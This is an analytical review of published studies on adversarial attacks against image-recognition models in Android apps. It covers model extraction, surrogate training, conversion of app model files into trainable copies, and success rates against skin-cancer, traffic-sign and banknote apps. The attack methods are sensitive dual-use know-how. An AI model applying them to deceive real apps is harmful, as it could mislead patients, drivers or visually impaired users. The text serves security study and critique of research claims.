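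The surrogates' results are closer together than chance would normally allow if each series had used new pictures, since four separate samples of 50 would typically spread over about 14 percentage points. Huang and Chen therefore probably reused the same 50 pictures. If so, the repeats show how much the result varies when someone repeats the procedure on those pictures, but not how much it would vary with other photographs of bougainvilleas. For a single result of 22 successes out of 50, a standard calculation gives a true rate of anywhere from 31% to 58%, so differences of a few points between rows, such as the dip at 30 retrained layers, are too small to interpret.

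### What does "clipping-aware noise" do?

Eleven of the 13 tests used an algorithm that, judging by its name and the paper cited for it, doesn't use gradients. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (Rauber and Bethge, 2020), the cited paper, describes a way to add random noise of an exact size to a picture. Adding noise pushes some pixels past pure black or pure white, and software cuts these back to the limit, which makes the total change smaller than intended. The paper gives a formula for how much to scale up the noise to compensate. Rauber and Bethge call an attack with such noise a "naive adversarial attack".

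Huang and Chen nevertheless list the algorithm among their white-box attacks, which normally work from gradients. If the software had drawn only one random pattern for each picture, the surrogate would have played no part and all three columns of the table should agree apart from luck, but they clearly differ. Foolbox, the library they used, also offers a version that draws noise repeatedly, 100 times by default. In that version, the surrogate could affect the result by determining which random patterns the attacker keeps. Huang and Chen most likely used this version, but they don't specify it in the paper.

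So only the last two rows of the main table directly test the idea behind the attack, that gradients computed on the surrogate also work against the app's model. They support it. With the gradient-sign method, the success rate rose from 16% using the base model to 34% and 40% using the surrogates, and with Carlini and Wagner's method it rose from 4% to 12% and 20%. But both tests used the same flower and the same kind of target.

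The algorithms were also allowed to change the picture by very different amounts. The gradient-sign method could change each pixel value by up to 0.025, or about six brightness steps out of 255. The noise had a total size of 20 over the whole picture, or about 13 steps per value if spread evenly. So the gradient-sign method did nearly as well as the noise with about half the change, as one would expect, since it calculates which way to move each pixel. Carlini and Wagner's method had a total of 0.2, which averages about an eighth of a step per value. Its low success rate may be due more to this small limit than to any weakness in the method.

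### Does the shared base model still matter?

Retraining more of the target's layers made the surrogate attack more successful. The surrogates fooled the flower model 36% to 48% of the time when every base layer was frozen, and 50% to 66% of the time when 10 to 60 layers were retrained. In the mango example, retraining protected the app because the attacker worked on the unchanged public layers. Here the attacker retrains the same layers for a related task, which evidently more than offsets that protection.

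However, the attacker retrains the surrogate's layers separately, with different pictures and only two classes, so the more layers both sides retrain, the fewer weights the two models share. If shared weights were the main reason for the attack's success, the success rate should have fallen. Training both models to recognise the same flower seems to have mattered more. It is also possible that retraining made the targets more fragile, and the paper gives accuracies only for targets with frozen layers. But fragile targets should also have misclassified more of the images made on the base model alone, and the success rate for those stayed between 12% and 20%.

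The researchers didn't train two-class surrogates on the wrong base model, which would have shown how much the shared base contributes. Their tests therefore can't separate the benefit of identifying the base from the benefit of training on the right class. This gap is important because identifying the base is a large part of their procedure.

Huang and Chen also left out the most obvious competitor for targets with frozen layers, the feature-matching attack by Wang and colleagues. They mention it but set it aside because they regard it as effective only against feature extraction, whereas app developers often retrain more of the model. That is a fair reason for wanting a more general method, but seven of the 13 laboratory tests had targets made by feature extraction, so they could have compared the two attacks directly.

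### From 63,112 apps to 38

For the field study, Huang and Chen collected apps from Google Play in categories that often involve pictures, such as medicine, cars and finance. They found 1,345 TFLite models, of which 1,120 were unchanged Google Mobile Vision models for detecting faces, barcodes and text. They removed the apps that contained only these unchanged models and looked for fine-tuned public models in the rest.

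| Stage | Apps | The 38 defeated apps as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from Google Play | 63,112 | 0.06% |
| With TFLite models | 394 | 10% |
| Without those that use only Google Mobile Vision | 114 | 33% |
| With a fine-tuned public model | 53 | 72% |

Other researchers quote the last figure, which is 71.7% before rounding. It applies to only about one in 1,200 of the apps collected. A 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues reports it correctly, as 38 of 53 apps that use transfer learning. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, shortens this to success against more than 70% of "real-world Android applications", which could lead readers to think that most Android apps are vulnerable.

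The 53 apps contain 56 fine-tuned models. Twenty-six of the apps classify images, 15 divide them into regions, 11 detect objects and one estimates body poses. The breakdown by base model matches that of the 43 fine-tuned models in the 2021 study by Huang and colleagues, except for three more MobileNet classifiers and ten more models that divide images into regions. The two collections of apps probably overlap a good deal, so the second study does not independently confirm the first.

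Huang and Chen count an attack as successful if the altered images of the chosen class deceive the app and people don't notice the alteration, but they don't state how many images had to work. It could have been one out of 50 or a majority. They give no success rate for 35 of the 38 apps, and they don't name the algorithm or the budget for any of them.

The 38 defeated apps also include at least 12 that the published method doesn't cover, since only 26 of the 53 apps classify images. The paper describes a surrogate that sorts whole pictures into two classes, but it doesn't explain how to use one against a model that marks out regions of a picture, or what would count as a wrong output there. The attack may well work on these models in some form, since they are built on similar networks, but the paper presents no evidence that it does.

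Huang and Chen give two reasons for the 15 failures. Some apps had no label file, so the researchers could not select a class to attack. For others, such as an app for recognising prostate cancer, they could not find enough pictures to train a good surrogate. They don't say how many failures each reason explains. Neither reason means that the app's model resisted the attack. A more determined attacker could read the labels off the app's screen or obtain medical pictures from a hospital, so the failures are weak evidence that those apps are safe.

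### A skin check, a stop sign and a banknote

The paper describes three of the defeated apps in detail, chosen because people might rely on them for important decisions. All three use MobileNetV1 as their base model, but their developers retrained different amounts of it.

| App | Base layers retrained | Chosen class | Most-confused class | Fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | All | Melanoma | Nevus (a mole) | 47 of 50 (94%) |
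| Traffic signs | None | Stop | Do not overtake | 38 of 50 (76%) |
| Banknotes | Top 28 | 500 rupees | 100 rupees | 28 of 50 (56%) |

The skin-cancer app uses a photograph of a patch of skin to advise the user whether to see a dermatologist. Huang and Chen found pictures of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, through Google's dataset search engine. In their published example, the app identified the original picture as melanoma and recommended seeing a doctor, but it responded to the altered picture with "You have healthy skin".

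The researchers describe this as a healthy result with high confidence, but the app's screen shows that the model gave 66% to "not recognized", 19% to melanoma, 8% to nevus and 6% to another harmless growth. The model had failed to recognise the picture, and the app responded with a reassuring message. Part of the fault therefore lies in the app's design. An unaltered picture that the model could not recognise, such as a blurred one, might well produce the same message.

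The traffic-sign app uses a phone's camera to detect important road signs and remind the driver what to do. In the example, it reported an altered stop sign as a speed limit. This closely matches the laboratory result, in which the enhanced attack fooled a frozen MobileNetV2 on 78% of stop signs.

The banknote app reads out the currency and value of a photographed note for people with impaired vision. It mistook an altered picture of a 500-rupee note for a 2,000-rupee one. The attack's success rate was 56%, again in line with the laboratory results of 56% to 62% for a similar number of retrained layers with the most-confused class.

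The app didn't give the answer that the surrogate was trained to confuse with the right one in any of the three examples. The melanoma became "not recognized" instead of a mole, the stop sign became a speed limit instead of a ban on overtaking, and the 500-rupee note became 2,000 rupees instead of 100. Huang and Chen say the enhanced attack works by pushing a picture across the boundary with the most similar class. These examples suggest that the alterations often do something cruder, such as removing the features that identify the chosen class, so that the app returns whichever class then scores highest. Three pictures are too few to confirm this, and the paper doesn't list the wrong answers for the other 110 successes.

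Huang and Chen also adapted their tools to PyTorch Mobile, a rival system for running models on phones. They only had to search for a different file ending, compare models against a different public library and load them with different commands. They tested the adapted tools on two apps picked at random. One describes obstacles to people with impaired vision and uses a MobileNetV2 with frozen layers. The other identifies crop diseases for farmers and uses an InceptionV3 whose developer retrained the top 20 layers. For each app, the paper shows one picture before and after alteration, with a wrong answer for the altered version, but it reports no success rates. The demonstrations show that the procedure isn't tied to TFLite. The researchers expect it to work for text and speech models too, but didn't test any.

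### Did the new attack beat the old one on the same apps?

Huang and Chen give the new attack's gain over the 2021 one as 56.67% for the skin cancer app, "2.3 times better" for the stop sign app and 143.48% for the banknote app. The arithmetic suggests that, for at least two of the three apps, they did not run both attacks on the same 50 pictures.

A success rate of 56% that is 143.48% higher than another implies that the other was 23%:

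$$\frac{56 - 23}{23} = 1.4348$$

But 23% is not a possible success rate with 50 pictures. Eleven successes would be 22% and twelve would be 24%, which would make the gain 154.55% or 133.33%. The stop-sign figure also implies 23%, since (76 − 23)/23 is 2.30, and no whole number of successes out of 50 gives 2.3 under any reading of "times better". The 2021 study reported an average success rate of 23% for its ten models, so Huang and Chen most likely compared their results with this published average instead of running the old attack again. Their paper doesn't confirm this.

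If that is right, the two claimed gains compare different apps, different pictures and different algorithms. The 2021 average also includes pictures that some models may have misread before anyone altered them. The laboratory tests offer a fairer comparison. In those tests, the old attack on stop signs succeeded 34% of the time, so a rate of 76% would be about 2.2 times as high, not 3.3 times. For banknotes, the true gain could be larger than the paper claims, because the old attack fooled the laboratory's flower model only 12% of the time when 20 or 30 layers were retrained.

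The skin-cancer figure implies an earlier rate of 60%. The researchers may have rerun the old attack on this app and fooled it with 30 of the 50 pictures. Or they may have rounded up the 57% that the 2021 study reported for its own skin-cancer model, a different model based on MobileNetV2. If they did rerun the attack, the result is surprising, because the app's developer had retrained every layer of the base model, so images made on the public version should have had little effect. A rate of 60% would suggest that this model was easy to disrupt by almost any means, and that the new attack's 94% was due less to the surrogate than it seems.

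### A later test by other researchers

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, tested retrained surrogates on a much larger scale. They took nine image classifiers from the 2021 study and TensorFlow Hub, for tasks such as identifying plants, insects and sign language. For each one, they found the matching base model, retrained it on pictures for the app's task and used the retrained model to make adversarial images. They used 848 test pictures for a fruit model and 10,000 for each of the others, and counted only those that the target had classified correctly. They don't describe their surrogates as limited to two classes, so this tests the general approach, not Smart App Attack itself.

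The surrogates did much worse than Huang and Chen's best results suggest. With the largest budget, images made using them fooled the plant model 41% of the time, but the skin-cancer model only about 3% and a plant-disease model 2%. The average over the nine models was about 17%. The small budget explains at least part of the gap. Zhou and colleagues allowed a total change of 1.0, which is less than one brightness step per pixel value and a twentieth the size of Huang and Chen's noise. With Carlini and Wagner's method and an even smaller budget, Huang and Chen's surrogates had succeeded only 12% to 20% of the time.

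Zhou and colleagues also converted the nine models themselves into a form that let them compute gradients. Images made on these converted copies, with the same total change of 1.0, fooled the originals between 96% and 100% of the time. A surrogate retrained from the public base lacks the weights from the developer's own training, which the app's file contains.

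## How many app models can be fooled once they are extracted?

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, tested 245 different models from Android apps and report that they defeated 116 of them, or 47%. Using their own tool, AdvDroid, they attacked an app's model directly when they could obtain it, and otherwise sent it pictures and recorded its outputs. They did not try to find the public model behind each app. In one part of the study, they built surrogates on ResNet152, a large public network, and these defeated only 12 of 68 models. Huang and Chen report a much higher rate, 38 of 53 apps, but Deng and colleagues used a far stricter definition of defeat, which probably explains much of the gap.

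### From 62,583 apps to 245 models

The researchers collected 62,583 apps between May 2020 and October 2021, just over a third from Google Play and the rest from other stores. AdvDroid searched each app for files in a known model format and for code that loads a model. The code search can find models whose files are disguised, because the app still has to load them. The tool found models in 568 apps, about one in 110. A manual check removed 31 files that only looked like models, leaving 960 models.

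Many of the 960 models were duplicates, and the researchers kept one copy of each file, so a model found in a hundred apps counts the same as a model found in one. SenseTime and Megvii, two companies known for face recognition, supplied 216 of the 960 models, but these were all copies of four files. The 47% is therefore a share of distinct files, and the paper doesn't report the share of apps that contained a fooled model.

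The collection is more varied than those in the two earlier studies, which covered only TFLite. Of its 245 models, 128 use TFLite, and the rest use at least eleven other systems, such as TensorFlow, Caffe and NCNN. Only 84 are MobileNets, the family that most classifiers in the earlier studies were built on.

The 245 models fall into three groups by how well their developers protected them. In the first group, 177 models had readable files and used publicly available software. Another 60 used public software, but their developers had encrypted or otherwise hidden the files. For these, AdvDroid ran the app, waited for it to load the model and tried to copy the model from memory, which produced 27 usable files. The last eight used closed software that doesn't run outside the app. The researchers tested these eight, and the 33 hidden models they could not copy, by passing pictures to the model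 inside the running app.

### What the attacker may do

Deng and colleagues assume that the attacker can install the app on their own "rooted" phone. Rooting gives the attacker full control of the operating system, so they can watch the app load its model, read the app's memory and change its code. The attacker has no such access to the victim's phone, and can only send altered pictures to the victim's copy of the app.

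In their 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues consider the first half of this assumption practical, because anyone can download an app and take it apart. They consider control over the victim's pictures a strong assumption, because the person holding the phone normally decides which pictures the app receives.

### Why the model file is not enough

A model file takes in one block of numbers and returns another. The app's ordinary code converts a photograph into the input numbers and interprets the output. An attacker who has only the model file may not know how to prepare a picture for it or what "output 2" stands for.

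Small mistakes in preparing the input can make a model give wrong answers. *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) reports an example from an object-detection app. The model gave correct results when the picture was resized to 300 by 300 pixels, as the app does, but wrong ones at 256 by 256.

Brightness values can cause the same problem. Most apps rescale them before running the model, a step called normalisation. In one app, whose code Deng and colleagues print, the app subtracts 127.5 from each value and divides the result by 128.5, so black (0) becomes about −0.99 and white (255) about 0.99. If an attacker wrongly guesses that the app divides by 255, another common choice, black reaches the model as 0, the value it normally receives for mid-grey, and every picture looks washed out. The model may then give a wrong result even for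 an unaltered picture, and an alteration developed with this wrong scaling may fail in the real app.

AdvDroid recovers the missing information by tracing data through the app's code. The paper illustrates this with an app that recognises traffic lights. The tool first finds the instruction that runs the model, which the researchers call the model inference site. It then follows three trails from there:

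- Going backwards from the model, it reaches the instruction that loads a file called light_model.tflite, so it knows which file the app uses here. This matters in apps with several models.
- Going backwards from the input, it passes a preprocessing step and reaches an Android function that creates an image, so it knows that the model expects a picture.
- Going forwards from the output, it finds that the app picks the highest-scoring answer and then chooses among three cases. Case 1 displays a green light, case 2 a red one and case 3 a yellow one.

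Using the third trail, the tool can work out what each output means even if the app has no label file. About half of the 960 models came with such a file. In 43 apps, the output numbering followed a public dataset, where output 1 might mean "person". The tool reads the required picture size from the model's first layer and searches the nearby code for the normalisation constants.

AdvDroid identified an input source for 880 models and output labels for 562. The researchers checked these results by feeding suitable samples to the models, and found that the input source was correct for 853 (97%) and the output labels for 509 (91%). Across all 960 models, including those for which the tool found nothing, it correctly identified 89% of the inputs but only 53% of the outputs. The researchers also compared extracted models with the originals running in the apps, and 475 models (98.6% of those compared)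 gave nearly the same outputs in both places.

### Building a test set from the labels

The researchers also needed pictures with known correct answers to test a model. They didn't have the developers' pictures, so AdvDroid looked up each label in public collections such as ImageNet and in image search engines. Because a search can return the wrong object, such as a banana for "apple", the tool used the model itself to check which label belongs to which output.

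The tool ran all the candidate pictures through the model and kept only the answers with more than 70% confidence. It then labeled an output only if more than 80% of the pictures assigned to it came with the same label. For example, if the model confidently assigned 50 pictures to output 3, and 45 of them came from a search for "apple", the tool would label output 3 "apple". If only 35 came from that search, it would leave output 3 unlabeled.

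This produced 46 test sets with 251,765 pictures in total. There are far fewer sets than models, presumably because models with similar tasks shared a set. Before any attack, the models' accuracy on these pictures ranged from about 65% to 90%, according to a chart in the paper.

### What counts as a defeated model

Deng and colleagues picked 50 pictures at random for each class. An algorithm defeated a model if it could turn at least 80% of these pictures into adversarial examples by changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. Any wrong answer from the model counted. The total of 116 includes every model that at least one of nine algorithms defeated.

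The 80% threshold makes this a demanding test. In 2021, by contrast, Huang and colleagues counted two pictures out of ten as enough.

The budget, however, is large. Cao, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Black-box Attacks on Deep Learning Apps*, tried budgets from 4/255 to 20/255 on a model that identifies spoiled fruit, and judged that people can notice the changes from 16/255 upwards. Some of the pictures that fooled models in the 2022 study may therefore have been visibly altered.

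Deng and colleagues also do not say whether they first removed the pictures that a model already misclassified. If they did not, the 80% threshold is easier to reach than it seems. A model with 70% accuracy would misclassify about 15 of 50 unaltered pictures, so an attack would need to fool it on only 25 of the other 35, or 71%, to reach the required 40.

### Results by difficulty

The researchers sorted the models by how much work they had to do before they could attack them.

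| How the researchers reached the model | Models | Defeated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked directly, without preparation | 21 | 16 | 76% |
| Attacked after recovering the input format | 156 | 80 | 51% |
| Copied from memory | 27 | 7 | 26% |
| Hidden file, reached only by queries | 33 | 9 | 27% |
| Closed software, reached only by queries | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| All | 245 | 116 | 47% |

The paper's abstract presents the main result as a rise from 6.53% to 47.35% in the share of models fooled. The lower figure is the 16 models fooled without preparation, divided by all 245. It counts as failures the 224 models that the researchers could not attack without further work. Where a direct attack was possible, it succeeded on 76% of the models, a higher rate than in any other group. The rise therefore shows how many more models an attacker can reach after recovering input formats, copying files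 from memory and querying running apps, not that AdvDroid made the attack algorithms stronger.

The 47% success rate may also be too low, because the 245 models it is based on may include some that were never tested. Deng and colleagues write that they tested only image models, since they had too few of the other kinds, but their results table covers all 245. Image models make up 70% of the 960. If the share is similar among the 245, only about 172 could have been tested, and the researchers fooled about two-thirds of those.

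Another result suggests that many attacks failed because of the set-up, not because the models were robust. Before testing some defences, the researchers attacked 20 randomly selected undefended models with half the budget of the main test. Carlini and Wagner's method fooled them on an average of 99.2% of the pictures. Each model must therefore have been fooled on at least 84%, so all 20 would count as defeated. In the main test, with twice the budget, the same method defeated only 86 of the 204 models it was used on.

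Twenty models drawn at random from those 204 would almost never all come from the 86, so the researchers must have drawn them from a smaller group. That group was probably models whose gradients they could compute, since one of the defences involved retraining. Zhou and colleagues found something similar when they attacked app models through trainable copies, reporting an 89% success rate with changes a hundred times smaller than those they allowed when using surrogates. So the 47% may largely reflect how often the researchers had usable gradients and a correct input format. Wu and colleagues, who rebuilt both the trainable model and the code around it, found 56 of 100 commercial app models vulnerable, though the two studies drew on different collections of apps.

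Deng and colleagues also tested altered pictures inside the apps, either by replacing the model's input while the app was running or by modifying the app to read the altered picture from storage. Either method can reveal whether the app has a safeguard that the extracted model lacks. But they don't report how many of the 116 successful attacks they confirmed this way, and both methods require control of the phone running the app, which an attacker doesn't have when the phone is the victim's.

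### Which algorithms defeated the most models

Six of the nine algorithms use gradients: the one-step gradient-sign method, three that repeat it in smaller steps (PGD, BIM and MIM), and two that search for a small change (DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's). The other three need only the model's outputs. NES tries many random variations of a picture and uses the model's scores to estimate which changes would help fool the model. The boundary attack, which doesn't need scores, starts from a picture that the model already misclassifies and moves it gradually towards the original. The last algorithm is transfer from a surrogate.

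The table gives the number of models each one defeated. A dash means that the researchers did not run it on that group.

| Algorithm | Unprotected (177) | Copied from memory (27) | Queries only (41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 80 | 6 | – |
| Gradient-sign, one step | 77 | 3 | – |
| DeepFool | 70 | 5 | – |
| PGD | 68 | 6 | – |
| BIM | 64 | 5 | – |
| MIM | 60 | 5 | – |
| NES | 31 | 5 | 7 |
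| Boundary | 20 | 3 | 10 |
| Transfer from a surrogate | – | 5 | 7 |

Carlini and Wagner's method did best, although it had done badly in every earlier test that relied on transfer. The very small changes it makes to inputs rarely carry over to another model, but that doesn't matter if the attacker attacks the target model directly.

The one-step method's second place is harder to explain. All three versions that repeat the step fooled fewer models, even though repetition normally finds a better alteration within the same budget when the gradients are correct. One possible reason is that some gradients did not come from the target model, so the extra steps may have tailored the picture to the wrong network.

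The paper's account of TFLite raises the same suspicion. TFLite files don't support gradients, and Deng and colleagues considered it impossible to turn them back into trainable models. Many of them store their weights at lower precision (quantisation), and the rounding can't be undone. The researchers therefore write that they used gradient methods only on models whose gradients they could compute, and query or transfer methods on the rest. But 98 of the 177 unprotected models use TFLite, which leaves 79 for the gradient methods, and one of those methods, Carlini and Wagner's, defeated 80.

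So the researchers must have run gradient methods on at least one TFLite model, and probably on many. They say they rewrote existing transfer attacks to work with TFLite, so they may have computed the gradients on a surrogate. If they did, some of the defeats listed under gradient methods were transfer attacks, and surrogates defeated more models than the last row of the table shows. The paper doesn't give enough detail to settle this.

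In 2024, Zhou and colleagues converted 92.6% of a collection of 244 TFLite models into a trainable form, which had been thought impossible. Rounding destroys the developer's original weights, but an attacker doesn't need them because the app runs on the rounded weights, which are in the model file.

NES also did worse in the app study than in earlier work. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, the 2018 paper that Deng and colleagues cite for NES, reports a success rate above 99% when the attacker can query the model freely, but in the app study NES defeated only 43 of 245 models (18%). Differences in budget and in the number of queries may explain part of the gap. Models that don't take images as input, or whose input format the tool got wrong, would also lower the figure.

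Deng and colleagues tried all three attacks that need no gradients on 68 models. NES defeated 12 of them, the boundary attack 13 and transfer 12, so the three did about equally well. They call NES the most effective because it defeated 43 models in total, against 33 for the boundary attack and 12 for transfer, but that comparison is unfair to transfer, which they tried only on those 68.

### Surrogates built on ResNet152

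The surrogates started from a ResNet152 trained on ImageNet. It has 60.4 million weights, while the average model file in the collection is 4.35 MB, enough for only about a million weights at full precision. The researchers gathered pictures that suited the app's labels, labeled them with the app's model, and trained the ResNet152 to reproduce those labels. They allowed up to 100,000 queries per model. They then made adversarial images on the surrogate and gave them to the app's model. These attacks took 69 minutes per model on average, compared with about 10 minutes for the gradient methods.

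Attacks using the surrogates fooled 5 of the 27 models copied from memory, 4 of the 33 with hidden files and 3 of the 8 in closed software. That is 12 of 68, or 18%, compared with the 72% of apps that Huang and Chen fooled using surrogates built on the matching base model.

Applying the 80% threshold to the earlier studies removes most of this difference. In the 2021 study, only one of the ten models, the skin-cancer classifier, was fooled by any single algorithm on at least 80% of the pictures. None of Huang and Chen's 26 laboratory results with matched surrogates reached 80%, and of the three real apps for which they give a rate, only the skin-cancer checker did. These rates of one in ten and one in three come from far too few models to show that matched attacks do better than 12 in 68.

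The rates per picture look similar too. The ResNet152 surrogates improved with more queries, but graphs show their success staying at roughly 40% or below. Huang and Chen's matched surrogates fooled a fully frozen flower model 36% to 48% of the time. However, the ResNet152 attacks had a larger budget than Huang and Chen's gradient-sign test, so this comparison probably favors them.

The choice of targets may also have lowered the surrogates' success rate. Deng and colleagues tried them only on models that developers had protected, and these were hard to defeat by any method. Of the 27 models copied from memory, the gradient methods defeated between three and six, and the surrogates defeated five. The surrogates did about as well as attacks on the models themselves, so it isn't obvious that using surrogates limited the results. However, half of the 60 models with hidden files use TFLite, so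 the doubts about gradients apply here as well.

ResNet152 was probably not the best network for the purpose. Cao and colleagues trained 16 networks on the fruit app's answers and attacked the app through each one. They counted only pictures that the app had classified correctly.

| Type of surrogate | Average success per picture |
|---|---|
| VGG (the largest) | 51% |
| DenseNet | 38% |
| ResNet, including ResNet152 | 35% |
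| Small networks, including MobileNetV2 | 29% |

The small networks did worst, even though the 2021 study had identified a MobileNet as the fruit model's base. These figures therefore don't support the idea that ResNet152 did badly because its structure is unlike a typical phone model's. Cao and colleagues suggest that larger networks imitate the app's model more closely. With a VGG surrogate and a budget of 12/255, they fooled the ten apps from the 2021 study on an average of 67% of the pictures, ranging from 35% to 91%. They also did not look for a matching base, so the lack of one can't alone explain the poor result with ResNet152.

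The surrogate's ImageNet training may also have weakened the attack. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested attacks on commercial image-recognition services and found that, in object classification, pretrained surrogates were worse than those trained from scratch for untargeted attacks, the kind used here, which aim to cause any wrong answer. Mamede and colleagues, who studied detectors for faked faces, warn that a low transfer rate may mean that the surrogate and target are badly matched rather than that the target is robust.

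Evidence from robotics suggests that making an attack on the target's direct ancestor still helps. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) tested printed-style patches against OpenVLA, a model that controls robots. Patches made on OpenVLA's direct public ancestor cut its success rate to between 33% and 41%, depending on the method. Patches made on a model that shares only OpenVLA's language component cut the rate to between 44% and 45%, and patches made on a model that shares neither component did little better than random ones.

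Nobody has made that comparison for the 68 app models. For 41 of them, the researchers never obtained the model file, so they could not have found the base model by comparing layers. In a separate case study of a dash-cam app, Deng and colleagues used a MobileNet surrogate instead of ResNet152, and eight of their ten altered pictures fooled the app's model. They don't explain the switch or report how ResNet152 performed on the same app.

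## Is the base model still needed when other routes exist?

An attacker who can read an app's model file no longer needs the public model behind it. REOM, the tool that Zhou and colleagues built for their 2024 study, can usually turn the file into a model that supports gradients. An attacker who can't read the file can train a substitute on the app's answers, as Cao and colleagues did. For some iPhone apps, a third option is to use the Android version of the same app. Finding the right base model by comparing layers also requires a readable model file, and an attacker who has one no longer needs the base.

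### Rebuilding a trainable model from the app's file

Zhou and colleagues searched 173,905 Google Play apps from 2021 and 2022, found TFLite code in 674 of them and extracted 244 models. They then ran the models through two existing conversion tools. The first converts TFLite files to ONNX, a format for moving models between software systems, and the second converts ONNX to PyTorch, a training system that can compute gradients. Both conversions worked for only 16 of the 244 models.

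REOM adds a repair step between the two tools, which deals with the main causes of failure:

- Many phone models store each weight as a whole number from 0 to 255. The ONNX version then contains an extra operation that turns these numbers back into ordinary weights whenever the model runs, and the second tool can't handle it. REOM does the calculation once, in advance, and saves the result. For example, a stored value of 140, with a zero point of 128 and a scale of 0.02, becomes (140 − 128) × 0.02 = 0.24.
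- Some operations exist only in phone software. REOM replaces each one with basic operations that PyTorch supports. The operation that squeezes numbers into 8 bits, for instance, becomes a division, an addition and a cut-off at 0 and 255. This leaves out the rounding to whole numbers, which would block the gradient because a tiny change in the input usually leaves a rounded output unchanged.
- Developers sometimes write their own operations or use obsolete ones. REOM picks the supported operation with the most similar name, tries it on 100 random inputs and accepts it if the outputs differ from the original's by no more than 0.1.

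Matching by name worked in only 6 of 24 cases, and the other 18 account for all of REOM's failures. The 226 converted copies were usually close to the originals. On nine image classifiers, the copy's accuracy was within 1.4 percentage points of the original's.

The table shows how often pictures altered with BIM, an iterative gradient method, fooled these nine models. The limits apply to the total change over the whole picture.

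| Task of the app's model | Copy, limit 0.01 | Copy, limit 0.1 | Copy, limit 1.0 | Surrogate from the base, limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories | 90% | 96% | 100% | 11% |
| Plants | 73% | 81% | 100% | 41% |
| Cassava disease | 58% | 67% | 100% | 31% |
| Birds | 56% | 68% | 99% | 28% |
| Insects | 42% | 54% | 96% | 24% |
| Fruit | 3% | 28% | 100% | 4% |
| Skin cancer | 2% | 21% | 100% | 3% |
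| Plant disease | 1% | 15% | 100% | 2% |
| Sign language | 1% | 32% | 100% | 13% |

The paper's abstract reports a rise in success from 10% to 89% with changes a hundred times smaller, but those figures are for the ImageNet model alone. At the smallest limit on changes, the copies averaged 36% success across the nine models, and four of those models misread at most 3% of the pictures. The 36% average is still about twice the surrogates' 17%, which they reached with a limit a hundred times larger.

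The smallest changes would not survive in an ordinary image file, because image files store brightness in whole steps. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a total change of 0.01 can move at most 26 of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 picture by half a step or more, and saving the picture would erase the rest. An attacker could use such changes only by feeding numbers directly into the model. A total change of 1.0 can move every value by more than half a step, so the last two columns give the more realistic comparison.

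At that limit, the copies also let the attacker choose which wrong answer the model gives. Targeted attacks succeeded 91% of the time on average with the copies and 3% with the surrogates.

This route requires a readable file in a format the tool can convert, but no base model or training pictures. In Smart App Attack, Huang and Chen failed to attack some apps because they couldn't find enough pictures to train a surrogate. An attacker with a converted copy needs only the picture they want to alter.

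### What did the in-app testing tools find?

Wu and colleagues built a similar tool, ASTM, two years before REOM. They designed it for app stores that want to test the models in the apps they offer. ASTM reads the order of operations and the weights from the model file, undoes the 8-bit storage, and works out any missing settings from the size of each layer's input and output.

Suppose a layer slides a 3-by-3 window over a 224-by-224 picture and produces a 112-by-112 result. The window must move by

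$$\frac{224 - 3}{112 - 1} \approx 1.99$$

or two pixels at a time. Moving in steps of two, the window would fit only 111 times across the bare picture, so the layer must also add a border. With all the settings recovered, ASTM writes the model out again in Keras, another training system.

ASTM also rebuilds the app code around the model. It traces data through the app much as the tool by Deng and colleagues does, but then translates the code it finds into Python. This Python code runs outside the phone, so a tester can attack the model and its input processing together. The median reconstruction took 17 seconds.

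The main result, 56%, is the share of tested models that were vulnerable, not the share of apps. Wu and colleagues collected about 15,000 different apps in June 2021 and found models in 3,064 of them. Removing duplicates left 800 models. They tested 100 of these, all image models that used TensorFlow or TFLite. They don't report how many apps contained the 56 vulnerable models.

Of the 100 models, 62 alter photographs rather than recognise what is in them: 54 apply artistic styles and eight sharpen. These count as vulnerable if the attack lowered the similarity between the model's output and its usual output by at least 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical. Only 15 of the 100 classify pictures, read text or compare faces, and these count as vulnerable if the attack changed the answer on at least 12 of 20 pictures. Because only 38 models don't produce pictures, at least 18 of the 56 vulnerable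 ones must be style or sharpening models, whose failure would spoil a photograph but not cause a misreading.

The 56%, which comes from the 2022 work, also depends on how much the attack may change each pixel value. It applies to changes of up to 8 brightness steps, and with 16 steps the number of vulnerable models rose to 78. However, the test compares a model's answers before and after the attack, so a picture that the model always misread doesn't automatically count as a success. A later version of the tool, described in *TIM* (2024), again converted 100 commercial models into trainable form with high accuracy.

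Rebuilding the model and its input code also let Wu and colleagues search for objects that would confuse an app. They designed a tablecloth pattern that raised a hot dog recognition app's confidence that a knife was a hot dog from under 1% to 97%. For a map app, they searched for positions where a strip of paper tape on the road would make the app miss a lane or misidentify its type. They also found a background of dotted lines that cut a receipt recognition app's confidence from 99% to 10%. A person can see the cloth, the tape and the lines, so these aren't adversarial examples in the sense used here. The researchers call them physical attacks, but they ran the searches on digital images, and it's unclear from the paper whether anyone printed the cloth or the receipt.

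### Training a substitute on the app's answers

Cao and colleagues attacked the ten apps from the 2021 study without reading any model's structure or weights. They call this a black-box attack, although it requires changing the attacker's own copy of the app. They added a hidden screen to each app that calls the model with the same instructions as the app's own code, runs a folder of pictures through it and records the labels. They then trained a substitute model to give the same labels and used it to make adversarial images.

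The researchers used ImageNet pictures for three apps and a public set of skin-lesion photographs for the skin-cancer app. They found no suitable public collection for plants or actors, so they downloaded pictures from Google Images. They used four-fifths of each set for training and the rest as the pictures to attack.

A few hundred pictures may be enough to train a substitute model. For the flower app, attacks using a substitute trained on 367 pictures succeeded 28% of the time, while an untrained one did two to four times worse than the trained versions. With 687 pictures, the substitute agreed with the app 86% of the time, and more pictures improved the agreement very little. The researchers estimate that training on ImageNet, a much larger set, takes more than a week on a computer with eight older graphics processors.

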